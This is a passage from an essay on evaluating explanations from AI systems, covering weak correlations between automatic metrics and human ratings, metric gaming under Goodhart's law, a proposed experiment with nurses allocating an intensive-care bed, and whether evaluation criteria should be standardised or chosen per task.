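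Most of the correlations between the computed scores and these measures were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues also looked for groups of measures that rise and fall together. Scores for the answers grouped with people's ratings of answer correctness, but joint-F1 did not group with any human rating. This result is less decisive because the precision and recall used to calculate joint-F1 did group with the ratings of explanations.

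Earlier studies had similar results. Kayser and others compared 10 automatic scores with people's ratings of written explanations about images, and the best correlation was 0.29. Clinciu and others tested 11 scores on explanations of statistical models. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.39, while the correlation between two different human ratings of the same explanations was 0.82.

Schuff and colleagues also found that the correlation between joint-F1 and human ratings weakened over time, from moderately positive for older submissions to low or even negative for later ones. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Developers may raise joint-F1 in ways that don't help users. This explanation is plausible, but the study had only ten real systems spread over several years, so each period contains few. Correlations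 also tend to fall when systems become more alike, as they often do near the top of a leaderboard.

They oppose reducing the scores to one number, even by averaging, because the qualities can be independent. If a company replaces its model but keeps showing the old explanations, the explanations remain just as convincing but may become completely unfaithful to the new model. An average of the two scores would then fall without showing which one had changed.

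Ratings are also an imperfect measure of benefit. Buçinca and others compared two decision aids and found that people trusted one more and rated it as more helpful, but made better decisions with the other. The low correlations in the HotpotQA study are therefore evidence that joint-F1 doesn't predict what people like, but weaker evidence about whether it predicts good decisions, which the study didn't measure.

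Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, where researchers designed experiments that would measure benefit more directly. One concerns a nurse who has to decide which patient gets the only free bed in intensive care:

1. The nurse chooses a patient without help.
2. She sees an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency. Depending on her group, she also sees no explanation, an explanation of what would have to change for another patient to rank higher, or an attribution comparing two patients.
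3. She makes a final choice.

The system is right 80% of the time. The researchers would count how often nurses chose the right patient, how often they rejected good advice and how often they accepted bad advice. Nurses could also predict how the system would rank new patients, which would test whether they understood the system rather than whether they felt they did.

The group without explanations is essential because if nurses do better after seeing both the ranking and the explanation, the ranking alone may be responsible. The report describes designs but no results, so it doesn't show which metrics would predict success in such an experiment. It recommends checking faithfulness and stability before running a user study, which seems right because a study of a false explanation would mostly measure how persuasive it is.

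### Criteria for each task or common standards

The argument for choosing criteria to suit the task is that people need explanations for different purposes, as the loan applicant and the protein scientist do. Stumpf and colleagues make the same point about other uses of explanations. Someone improving a model should measure whether experts correct it better with explanations than without. An auditor needs explanations that are faithful, stable and available for as many cases as possible, but has little use for measures of how well people and the system work together. Stumpf and colleagues also list the auditor's own trust in the system as a criterion, which is odd, because an auditor can trust a system that should fail the audit.

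Stumpf and colleagues add that it is rarely possible to do well on every criterion at once. Using the same weights for everyone would therefore sacrifice something that some users need. It would also give developers a single target, which carries the risk that Schuff and colleagues describe.

In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue for common standards. Papers use different metrics, so readers can't compare their results, and researchers can choose the metrics that favor their own method. Seth and Sankarapu also cite Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the transparency of high-risk systems. A regulator deciding whether a bank's explanations are good enough needs an agreed way to measure them.

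The confusion they describe is real. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications on how to classify evaluation methods. But a legal requirement for transparency doesn't determine how much faithfulness to give up for conciseness. Someone would still have to decide that, and a standard would apply the same decision to hospitals, banks and employers.

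Seth and Sankarapu want benchmarks for particular fields such as healthcare and finance, and the Dagstuhl participants want experiment designs that others can reuse. Both goals would be compatible with standardizing how researchers measure each property while leaving the weights to people who know the task. A standard could fix the formulas, the range of settings and the fake heatmaps that every comparison has to include, and it could require a separate score for each criterion. Klein and colleagues have published all their individual scores, so a hospital that cares mostly about robustness can already calculate its own ranking.

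If the weights are left open, a bank could manipulate the ranking by calculating the scores first and then claiming that its task requires whatever its preferred method does best. It should therefore have to state its criteria, minimum scores and weights before it sees any results. For letters to rejected applicants, it might require a minimum level of faithfulness, then prefer the shortest explanation among the methods that pass. The bank would still have to defend the metric and baseline value behind the faithfulness requirement.
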